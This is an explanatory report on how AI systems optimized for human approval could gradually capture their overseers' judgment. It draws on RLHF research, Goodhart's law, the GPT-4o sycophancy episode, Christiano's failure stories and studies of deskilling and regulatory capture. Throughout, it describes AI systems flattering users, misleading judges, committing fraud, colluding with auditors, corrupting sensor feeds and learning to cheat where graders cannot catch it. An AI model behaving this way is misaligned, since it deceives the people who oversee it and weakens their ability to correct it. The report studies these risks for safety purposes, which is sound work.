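# How AI systems trained for approval could gradually capture the judgment of their overseers

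## How training on approval works, and how it can reach the people who judge

Approval optimization means training or selecting an AI system so that its outputs score highly with the people who judge them. The judges may be paid raters, customers, or the officials who decide whether to renew a contract. Developers rely on it because people can often recognize a good answer even when they couldn't write rules for producing one. But approval can rise either because the work has improved or because the judges have started judging differently.

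A change in how people or institutions judge an AI system's work matters most when they are also its overseers, meaning they have the authority to change, retrain or stop it. Over months or years, a system could shift its overseers' understanding toward whatever looks good, without violence and without anyone ever losing formal control. This report calls the result "epistemic capture", which is not an established technical term. The system would have shaped its overseers' beliefs and standards, so their approval would no longer work as a check on it.

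### From ratings to a trained model

The best-known form of approval optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. The rules of a game can supply the reward, but no rule supplies one for a helpful answer. Asking people to score every attempt would take far too much of their time, because a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a way to train with far fewer human judgments. People compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour, a predictor learned from their choices how to score behaviour, and the program trained on those scores.

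*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, treats much the same sequence as the canonical recipe:

1. A language model, already trained on example answers so that it follows instructions, writes outputs for a prompt. For each Reddit post, the researchers gathered summaries from the current model, its starting version and several other sources.
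2. People compare the outputs in pairs and pick the better one.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives every output a number, and the gap between two numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one output to the other. No gap means even odds; a gap of about 1.1 means three to one.
4. The language model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

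No person has to read what the language model writes during that last round of training, because the reward model stands in for the raters. The raters, in turn, stand in for the eventual users. Both are proxies, or measurable substitutes for something that people want but find harder to measure.

The method does improve models. In an example from Lambert, a large model fresh from its initial training continued a sentence about the US president in 2006 by naming George W. Bush, then went on to internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A model that had gone through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences. Newer training also uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and Lambert now counts RLHF as one component among several. Where an automatic check covers everything that matters, there is no judge to influence, but advice,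 analysis and policy work rarely allow such a check.

### Approval beyond the rating form

Paid raters are only one source of approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several others in its account of a failed update to GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. Before launch, it tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the update. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data.

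The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not just the use of clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial alone.

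An institution can apply the same kind of pressure without reinforcement learning. A firm might keep the AI sales assistant that sells the most, or a ministry might renew a system's contract because the ministry's success figures rose while the system was in use. After enough rounds of selection, the remaining systems are the ones whose use coincided with good figures, whatever caused those figures.

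### Goodhart's law and the judge's error

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone leans on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The simplest of them takes one line of arithmetic, which for approval reads:

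*rating = true quality + the judge's error*

In a made-up example, option A has a true quality of 8, and the judge correctly rates it 8. Option B has a true quality of 6, but the judge overrates it by 3 and gives it a 9. Anyone who selects by rating picks B, so the recorded rating is one point higher than it would have been with A, even though the work is two points worse.

Selecting outputs for high ratings also selects for the judge's errors, even if nobody cheats and the errors are random and average out to zero. A very high rating is more likely than an ordinary one to include an error in the output's favor. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of a top-rated output's lead over the rest is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

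Training adds a further difficulty because some of the judges' errors are systematic. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a person's feedback as a function of the example plus random noise. The noise largely cancels over many thousands of comparisons, but a taste that most raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, remains, and the reward model learns it as if it were quality. Training then consistently rewards the language model for satisfying that taste.

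How much harm this does depends on how common very large errors are relative to very large gains in quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also defines the discrepancy as the proxy minus the true goal, and draws on recent mathematical results for particular families of distributions. When very large errors are rarer than very large gains, harder selection still improves true quality. As very large errors become relatively more common, harder selection first stops helping and can then reduce true quality. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but they have not measured this. They acknowledge that nobody can check which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal.

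Some of the divergence shows up in experiments. Lambert reproduces a result from Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Developers call this over-optimization and limit it by penalizing the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Comparing two reward models can expose the quirks of one, but if the raters behind both halves share a mistake, both reward models will learn it and the comparison won't reveal it.

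### Three ways to raise a rating

If an accurate judge would give option B a 6, its maker could improve the work until it deserves a 9. The maker could also get a 9 by hiding a serious defect from the judge, but the rating would fall once someone pointed the defect out. Or the judge could come to believe that the defect is not a defect. The 9 would then stand even if the judge knew all the facts, and the next piece of work with the same flaw would get a 9 too.

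A rating can rise because the work improves, because something misleads the judge about this piece of work, or because the judge's beliefs or standards change in a lasting way. Epistemic capture happens through these lasting changes. Falsifying figures is one way to mislead the judge. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which changes the measure but not what the students have learned.

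Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines asking an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that turns out to be full. In one version, the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and clicks thumbs-up, but would have objected on learning how the assistant got it. In another version, the assistant never mentions that the restaurant is full and persuades the user to want to eat somewhere else. The user is again satisfied, but the assistant has changed what they want. A single change of this kind is hardly capture, but Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, notes separately that what people want changes over time and that AI models might influence the change.

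Theorists use the term "influenceable preferences" when a system's actions can change people's preferences or judgments, including the judgments used to score it. Some have built formal accounts of what a system should do in that position. This influence can occur even if nothing in the system represents an aim of changing anyone. Maier and colleagues cite the standard example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users do, and therefore the data developers use to train the next version. If some outputs happen to make people slightly easier to please, and their later approval counts in favour of the system that produced those outputs, training or selection will favour more such outputs.

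When training scores one answer at a time, with raters who never meet the system again, it does not reward the system for making raters more lenient later. That incentive arises when developers reward results over long periods, or when they retrain on the reactions of people who have used earlier versions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the failed update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This is a sensible remedy for flattery that people soon regret, but it could also reward a system when users' standards have shifted in its favour, unless developers check the result against something other than user satisfaction.

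A lasting change in a judge's standards can also be an improvement. A radiologist who works with a good diagnostic program may learn to see tumours she used to miss, and she will then have good reason to rate the program more highly. Her judgment has not been captured if she would still mark the program down when it got worse. The formula has a related weakness, because assessing "true quality" requires a standard, and the judge's own standard may have changed. In principle, one can use a standard that the system has not influenced, but this may be hard to find once most people in a field use the same system.

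### Corrigible systems and correctable situations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, proposed the term "corrigibility" in 2014. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Human Control* (2023) also requires the system to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

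Correctability is broader, because it requires that people would in fact make the needed corrections and that those corrections would work. This depends on the overseers' judgment and will as well as on the system's compliance. For example, a benefits office might have an AI system that any manager could shut down at once with one click. But every figure on the managers' screens looks excellent, and over the years they have come to treat those figures as the definition of good service. The system is corrigible in the simple sense, but its faults will remain because the managers see no reason to correct it.

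A fault gets corrected only if someone notices it, wants it fixed, has the power to fix it, and knows what would be better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) divides similar ground a little differently. In its account, an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of the remedy), self-control, and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers both noticing the fault and knowing the remedy. A stop button provides only causal power. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, and the paper mentions a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that the mind inevitably wanders.

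The GPT‑4o episode quickly met all the conditions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday its staff could see that the behaviour was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The old version was still available, and people inside the company still had a standard of good behaviour that the new version, though popular, failed to meet. A slow capture would erode that standard. It could also remove the wish to go back and, if nobody maintains the older methods, the means to do so. A state that persists because people have lost the means or the will to change it is called lock-in.

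One proposed defence is scalable oversight, a set of methods, usually involving other AI systems, meant to let people judge work they could not evaluate alone. Dragan expects it to help a great deal but doubts that it will be perfect. It mainly helps people notice faults and know how to fix them, and has much less effect on whether they want to fix them.

Writers hold three main views of where this leads. The first is that optimizing measured results slowly takes control away from people. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, set out an early form of this view. The second is that oversight decays even when no system sets out to influence it. The third is that people would repair a slow capture, or else it would end in an open seizure of power. The three views differ on five questions: whether training on approval teaches systems to mislead their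 judges; whether systems that please people change what those people believe; whether overseers with AI help can still tell good work from work that looks good; whether a system is still correctable when its overseers no longer want to correct it; and whether captured judgment can be recovered.

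## The view that optimizing measured results slowly takes steering away from people

Part I of Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes an AI catastrophe in which society gets better and better at achieving whatever it can measure, while people gradually lose their influence over where it is heading. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He argued that failure would probably look different from the common picture of a powerful, malicious system that takes its makers by surprise. The failure in Part I doesn't require any system to seek power, while Part II covers systems that do. He thought the two problems would matter most if researchers fail at intent alignment, or building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

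### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Christiano gives the example of a campaigner who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many arguments and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to search for whatever leads him to vote for Alice. Both methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short period, because each attempt quickly shows what to try next.

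Helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to improve in this way. Bob needs to know whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants, which the vote count doesn't measure. Asking him whether he feels well informed doesn't work either, since skilful propaganda would also make him feel that way. Christiano argues that a helper must understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. They still use data, but without that understanding they wouldn't know what to learn from it.

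He lists other pairs. Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge, raising reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping people live well, and increasing wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing effective control over resources. Institutions already lean toward the more measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a huge range of strategies and actions, as long as something scores the results.

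People could lose influence over the future without getting any worse at thinking. Christiano describes people reasoning and talking about the future they want as a powerful force that steers society today, but one that loses influence because reasoning developed through trial and error improves faster. One could object that AI will also strengthen people's reasoning by teaching and explaining. Christiano allows for this in a later story, where people have excellent AI tutors and still fall behind the automated economy. The strength of the objection depends on whether developers can train a system to help people understand things when nobody can score understanding directly. They might train it on questions with known answers and find that the skill carries over to other questions. If it does, much of the difference in how fast the two kinds of reasoning improve would disappear.

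### Proxies and their repair

*What failure looks like* describes investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes use the profits to try to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. The investors still own their assets, but their decisions no longer have the effects they think they have.

In another of Christiano's examples, police forces reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. They may do this at first through better policing, but later they do it by creating a false sense of security, hiding information about their failures, and suppressing complaints through coercion and manipulation. Similarly, if the aim is for laws to look as though they address real problems, Christiano expects the eventual method to be undermining people's ability to perceive problems, along with telling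 ever more convincing stories about where the world is going and what matters in it.

Of these examples, legislation comes closest to epistemic capture, because people stop recognizing the problem at all.

For a while, people can repair the proxies. Suppose a city notices that complaints against its police have fallen because the complaint form has become hard to find. It can survey a random sample of households instead. If reassuring publicity then lifts the survey results, the city can add hospital records of assaults. Each repair works because somebody understood why the number no longer reflected actual safety.

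Christiano expects this job to outgrow human reasoning as the whole system becomes more complex. The city could ask AI systems to propose better measures, but it would still have to choose among the proposals. If officials can't work out which one is sound, they can only try several and keep those that seem to work, judging perhaps by the number of scandals over the next five years. Repair then also depends on trial and error, and the number of scandals is another proxy. A five-year count is harder to game than last month's complaints, but it still misses problems that nobody discovers. Christiano adds that the combined effect of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, will eventually work against large attempts at reform.

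*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) places the difficulty at the same point. When people can read a record of what a system did and see whether it was bad, developers have a ground truth they can use to fix the fault and check again. But if the system is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex for them to follow and its faults too subtle for them to catch, leaving developers without a reliable starting point for the next fix.

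### From judging designs to trusting sensors

Christiano described the process in more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). The story opens with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, invest money based on AI-generated audits, and design drones for the military. People can still follow most of what is happening. They train a system to design factories by judging whether its designs look good, much as raters judge a summary.

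That stops working once people no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing, or how a design trades cost against quality and robustness. People then judge results instead, checking that products sell, investment accounts grow, and cities survive in elaborate war games. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) said that, in general, the less people understand a domain, the more they have to train systems on the outcomes of the systems' decisions. He compared this to a breeder selecting organisms by how well they do, ignoring how they make decisions.

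Results can also mislead, as some early accidents in the story show. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's system colludes with the auditors who value its output, and the quarterly report shows revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything appears fine.

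None of these is hard to fix. Owners add penalties that apply later. If an investment turns out to be a fraud, the adviser receives a large negative reward, however good the balance looked at the time. Systems trained this way learn to use the current balance only as evidence about their real goal, which includes nothing looking suspicious next year. This stops a great deal of fraud, but the penalty applies only if the fraud is discovered. If, for example, a fraud adds 1 point to a system's score and its discovery subtracts 100, fraud still raises the score on average when the chance of discovery is below 1 in 100. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

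A system that has been penalized in this way could therefore learn to stop cheating, or learn which kinds of cheating people detect and avoid only those. Both behaviors avoid the penalty equally well. Christiano called this a fork in the road and said he didn't know which way training would go. He also warned of "overfitting to the problems you're able to correct".

The audits also improve. Corrected figures replace the original ones, more auditors check the first ones, and cameras and email records would reveal anyone who threatened an auditor. Collusion becomes harder because it requires more parties. But nobody checks the last auditor in the chain, and people can judge its work only by whether a correction ever appears.

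More sensors help for a similar reason. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others still show the scene. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Three checks that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they all share the same blind spot. Later in the story, machines build and deploy nearly all the sensors and the network that carries their readings, so people can't tell how many independent checks they have, even though they can count the cameras.

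The system does handle some serious dangers. At one stage, untraceable drones enter cities to steal, kidnap and extort. New regulations and surveillance make the attacks traceable, so any AI system that might cause such harm would now be penalized for it, and people end up safe. They don't understand how the regulations work, but they know that they work because the attacks have stopped. They judge arms treaties the same way, by the fact that nobody is dying. So the fixes succeed against any harm that people would eventually notice, and each success gives people another reason to trust the system.

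AI watchdogs offer another kind of protection. For a time, they can explain how a particular change adds to a growing danger, and people act on the warnings and prevent real trouble. But models trained to look for frightening stories will always find some. As the world gets harder to understand, people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, and they grow numb to both. If they investigate, ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Anyone who takes a factory apart to inspect it finds masses of incomprehensible components. Only another AI system can tell whether the factory makes widgets or weapons, and that system was rewarded in training for keeping trouble out of the reports.

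A warning is evidence of a fault only if it is more likely when there is a fault than when there is none. An auditor that reports a fault in every factory therefore provides no evidence, and neither does one that never reports any. Hiring more of either kind, or one of each, leaves people as uncertain as before. At this stage many people still want to correct faults and have the authority to do so, but they don't know where the faults are.

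The story ends in violence, but people lose any real oversight well before that. They never have a general method for building better sensors. They can use existing sensors to train systems that design new ones, but that work always optimizes something they can already measure. Real improvements come from people anticipating problems by thinking about them, which is far too slow.

### What the story assumes

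Christiano's 2021 story differs from his central forecast in three ways: alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each.

The word "outer" in the title refers to Christiano's main simplification. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective captures what developers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the resulting system pursues that objective. In the story, inner alignment turns out to be surprisingly easy, so the systems keep trying to make things look good to people, even in situations far from their training. Christiano named other possibilities. A system might pursue only the score that its own copy receives, or it might have an unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power later. He thought failure would then usually come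 earlier and look different, and that adding sensors would help much less. He also expected some researchers, for example at MIRI, to find his version extremely implausible for this reason.

Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to get from a somewhat strange world to one that changes too fast for anyone to follow. He set his story near the 3-year end, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower transition would be far less frightening, mostly because people could solve problems as they arose.

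For much of the story, people could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. Its own AI systems could give it good forecasts of the consequences. The story assumes that AI works well enough over long periods that nobody can compete without it, that rival states don't agree to stop together, and that a large research effort finds no better way to train the systems. Christiano doubted that society would be even this competent and united. He thought an earlier collapse was also likely, in which AI systems committed fraud and theft so widely that people could hardly fail to notice.

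His more recent statements describe the same mechanism on a shorter schedule. In October 2026, he predicted that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But he now stresses the danger of a fast, open takeover. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of one at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If he is right about the speed, there may not be enough time for proxies to drift, for people to repair them, and for them to drift again. The slow version would then apply mainly if AI development slows down.

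### Honest answers and human approval

Much of the trouble in the 2021 story involves deception, so a natural remedy is to build systems that don't deceive. People would give detailed feedback, be told honestly what each plan would do, and have the final say. Critics argue that this can fail even if every answer is honest, because of how the plans reach the people who approve them.

Suppose a transport ministry has an AI system draft 10,000 plans and then reviews the one its officials are most likely to approve. Even if every statement in the plan is true and the system answers every question truthfully, this selection will tend to favor a plan whose worst drawbacks are where officials rarely look over an equally good plan whose drawbacks are obvious. True statements in a well-chosen order can also persuade people of many things, even if nothing in the system aims to manipulate them.

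One argument is that a plan can be bad even if well-informed people approve of it, because their immediate approval is only part of the evidence about what they value. Other evidence includes their behaviour, the bargains they strike with one another, the standards of their communities, and what they would think after reflection or some years later. These sources usually agree reasonably well, but selecting plans strongly for immediate approval weakens the agreement, as Goodhart's law would predict.

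Some mistakes are simple. The officials forget to ask about an effect they would have cared about at once, or they judge the plan by respectable measures that leave out something important, or they become invested in it and explain its problems away. Other mistakes come from plans that postpone the real decision, for example by committing the officials to learn more and then follow a certain procedure. The procedure may sound wise and still lead people with very different values to the same conclusion, in which case it has discarded most of what they cared about at the start. An inspector may also find a plan so interesting that it changes how she judges plans. She can then no longer use her old standard to check the new one, even though nobody has lied to her.

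The officials could ask the system what they would object to if they fully understood the plan, and that would help a good deal. But any explanation leaves something out. To avoid misleading omissions, the system would need a good grasp of what matters to the officials and a reason to act on it, which is most of what alignment was meant to provide.

The argument is weaker when there is less selection. If the ministry had asked for three plans from a system whose training did not reward approval, the officials' judgment would be a much better guide. Even after an extensive search, the officials can still veto any plan whose faults they can see.

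### Why there may be no moment of recognition

Christiano wrote in 2019 that there may be no single point at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, and there might be strong popular movements for reform, but without a clear diagnosis they would mostly try to fix the wrong things. A few states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, and everyone else would take that as a lesson. Appearing prosperous is also one of the easily measured goals that the system is optimizing, so a comparison between countries would favour those that didn't slow down.

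Well-informed people would have honest reasons to disagree. People really would be getting richer for a while, and in the 2021 story they are also healthier, better educated and happier in every way they can measure. Over any short period, the loss of control would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying or agents who serve themselves instead of the people who hired them. Someone could fairly ask whether the purposes AI systems advanced were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

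Institutions could set a threshold in advance and act when it is crossed, but they would need a measure that the process hadn't already affected. Christiano doubts they are ready even for faster, more obvious trouble. In an interview that the blogger thezvi excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

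### What would count against the view

Christiano's theory predicts good news right up to the end, which could make it hard to disprove, but he suggested a way to test it earlier. In the 2023 talk, he called his conclusions speculative, put their likelihood in the tens of percent, and said that if the problems were real, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance. If developers keep training capable systems on outcomes and no such evidence appears, that would count against his view.

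The most direct thing to test is whether penalties teach systems to be honest or to cheat more cleverly. Researchers can penalize a system for the cheating that its graders catch, then look for cheating that the researchers can see but the graders had no way to catch. If both kinds fall together as systems become more capable, later penalties teach honesty and the 2021 story breaks down early. The results so far are not very reassuring. Christiano and Wiblin report that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly, which leaves open how often this happens and whether the share is rising.

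In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models, the apparent quality of AI output was improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work was hard to check. This is one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks, with no controlled comparison, and he doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, by April 2027, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can verify the answer.

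Christiano's view predicts improvement on easily checked work, so seeing it would do little to test the view. Improvement on work that is hard to check would be evidence against it. Researchers could look for such improvement in questions that nobody can check when the system answers but that later events settle, such as long-range forecasts.

The watchdog passage suggests a test. Researchers could plant known faults in some of a set of complex automated operations, have AI watchdogs produce true and invented warnings about the whole set, and ask people to tell which warnings are true, using whatever AI help they like. If people could keep doing this even as the operations and the watchdogs moved well beyond what they could understand unaided, the later stages of the story would lose the step they depend on.

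## The view that oversight decays even when no system sets out to influence it

Christiano's story depends on AI systems that search for whatever raises a score. Other writers think overseers could stop being an effective check without this search, because people get tired, lose skills they no longer practise, and take on the outlook of those they deal with every day. If they are right, even a system that nobody trained for approval could end up with worse overseers than it started with.

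### How the job wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this case about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human direction. Agents often ask the user's permission before taking the next step, so the user is both a customer who wants the job finished and an overseer who should be catching mistakes. Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation but reports no new experiment.

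Approval fatigue sets in when a user has to respond to many approval requests. After approving fifty harmless steps, the user may hardly read the fifty-first, which deletes a database. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect even someone who is alert. People also agree more readily with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

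Skill fades more slowly. Someone who hands work to an agent gets less practice looking for evidence, comparing explanations and doubting claims, and a beginner may never learn to do these things. Experts can also rely too heavily on an agent, as Mitchell and colleagues note of experienced developers working in a programming language that is new to them.

Even a skilled overseer can lose situation awareness, her grasp of what is happening and what it implies. After watching an agent edit files, call other programs and revise its plan for an hour, she may not know enough about the current state of the work to step in. Developers in this position take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

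The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator's main remaining job is to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their version as "oversight degrades the overseer".

A tired reviewer's approval no longer works as a check, but this is not quite epistemic capture, because his standards haven't changed. Loss of skill comes closer to capture, since people who have forgotten what good unaided work looks like have less to compare the system's work against.

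One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow a long plan as it runs. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons adapting would be hard, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Some of the evidence about agents is users' own reports of boredom and wandering attention, and we can learn little about lasting skill from those reports.

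### Skill loss among colonoscopists

One measured case comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the centres used the tool on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

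The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years' experience.

Before they had the tool, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After its introduction, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

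The examinations that used AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, compared with 22.4% for unaided examinations in the same months. Both rates were lower than the 28.4% from before the tool was introduced, although the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant. Anyone who looked only at the later months would conclude that the tool was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit reported in earlier trials of such tools came from a decline in the unaided doctors used for comparison. In any kind of oversight, if people get worse at working without a system, the system looks better by comparison, even if its own work hasn't improved.

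The study can't establish that the tool caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. The researchers also had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

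However, the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found stayed almost the same. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible for the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that found no significant drop after doctors stopped using a similar tool, so any loss may be temporary.

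The Polish result is therefore a warning sign that needs to be tested in a randomized trial. The study also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, which is a related but different skill from catching an AI system's mistakes. If the effect is real, though, it appeared within months among very experienced doctors, and it doesn't depend on the tool being trained to win their approval.

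### Regulators who come to share an industry's outlook

Institutions can lose more than alertness. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

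Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, treats this as one of many decisions in which American regulators gave banks what they wanted in the years before the crisis that began in 2007. The usual theory of regulatory capture explains these decisions by regulators' self-interest, such as their interest in bribes, their agency's budget or a better-paid job in the industry. Kwak, a law professor, thinks this theory is incomplete because regulators can sincerely try to serve the public while getting their idea of the public interest from the industry. He calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen.

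People trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those with high status even when the status is irrelevant, and adopt the views of people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support the first two of these tendencies. In one experiment, participants offered more money to players whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random.

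Kwak writes that in 2010, staff from the new federal consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who actually worked for a bank regulator. Regulators often station employees inside the biggest firms, where they spend their days with the people they supervise.

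It is very hard to tell a captured regulator from a persuaded one. There was a reasonable argument that a single set of rules on late fees would make credit cheaper, and someone could have accepted it on its merits. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that good data on social influence are scarce. Cultural capture doesn't need bribery, but he also thinks firms cultivate this influence on purpose where they can.

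Kwak wrote about people, and his account applies to AI most directly where an overseer shares a profession, friends and career prospects with the staff of an AI company. It might also apply to the systems themselves. An official who has watched a system solve hard mathematical problems may start to defer to it on welfare policy, where it has much less of a track record.

His account also suggests a defence. He contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and so are less likely to identify with industry. Until the consumer bureau was created in 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect consumers from banks.

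### States and cultures that need people less

A regulator with the right outlook still works within a state and a culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that both could drift away from human interests as AI takes over people's work. They think institutions have served people fairly well partly because institutions needed them.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it can't neglect them too badly, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. AI could weaken both constraints. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If machines ran the police and the army, fewer people would be in a position to stop an abuse by refusing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can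 be less attentive to the public. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it already had strong democratic institutions when the money came.

Elections could continue while ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards might still meet, but use more AI to review decisions too complex for their members to follow. This could happen even if no system tries to please anyone. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society as a whole can drift even while every AI system follows its own instructions exactly.

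The argument about culture starts with how ideas spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all of them have needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily.

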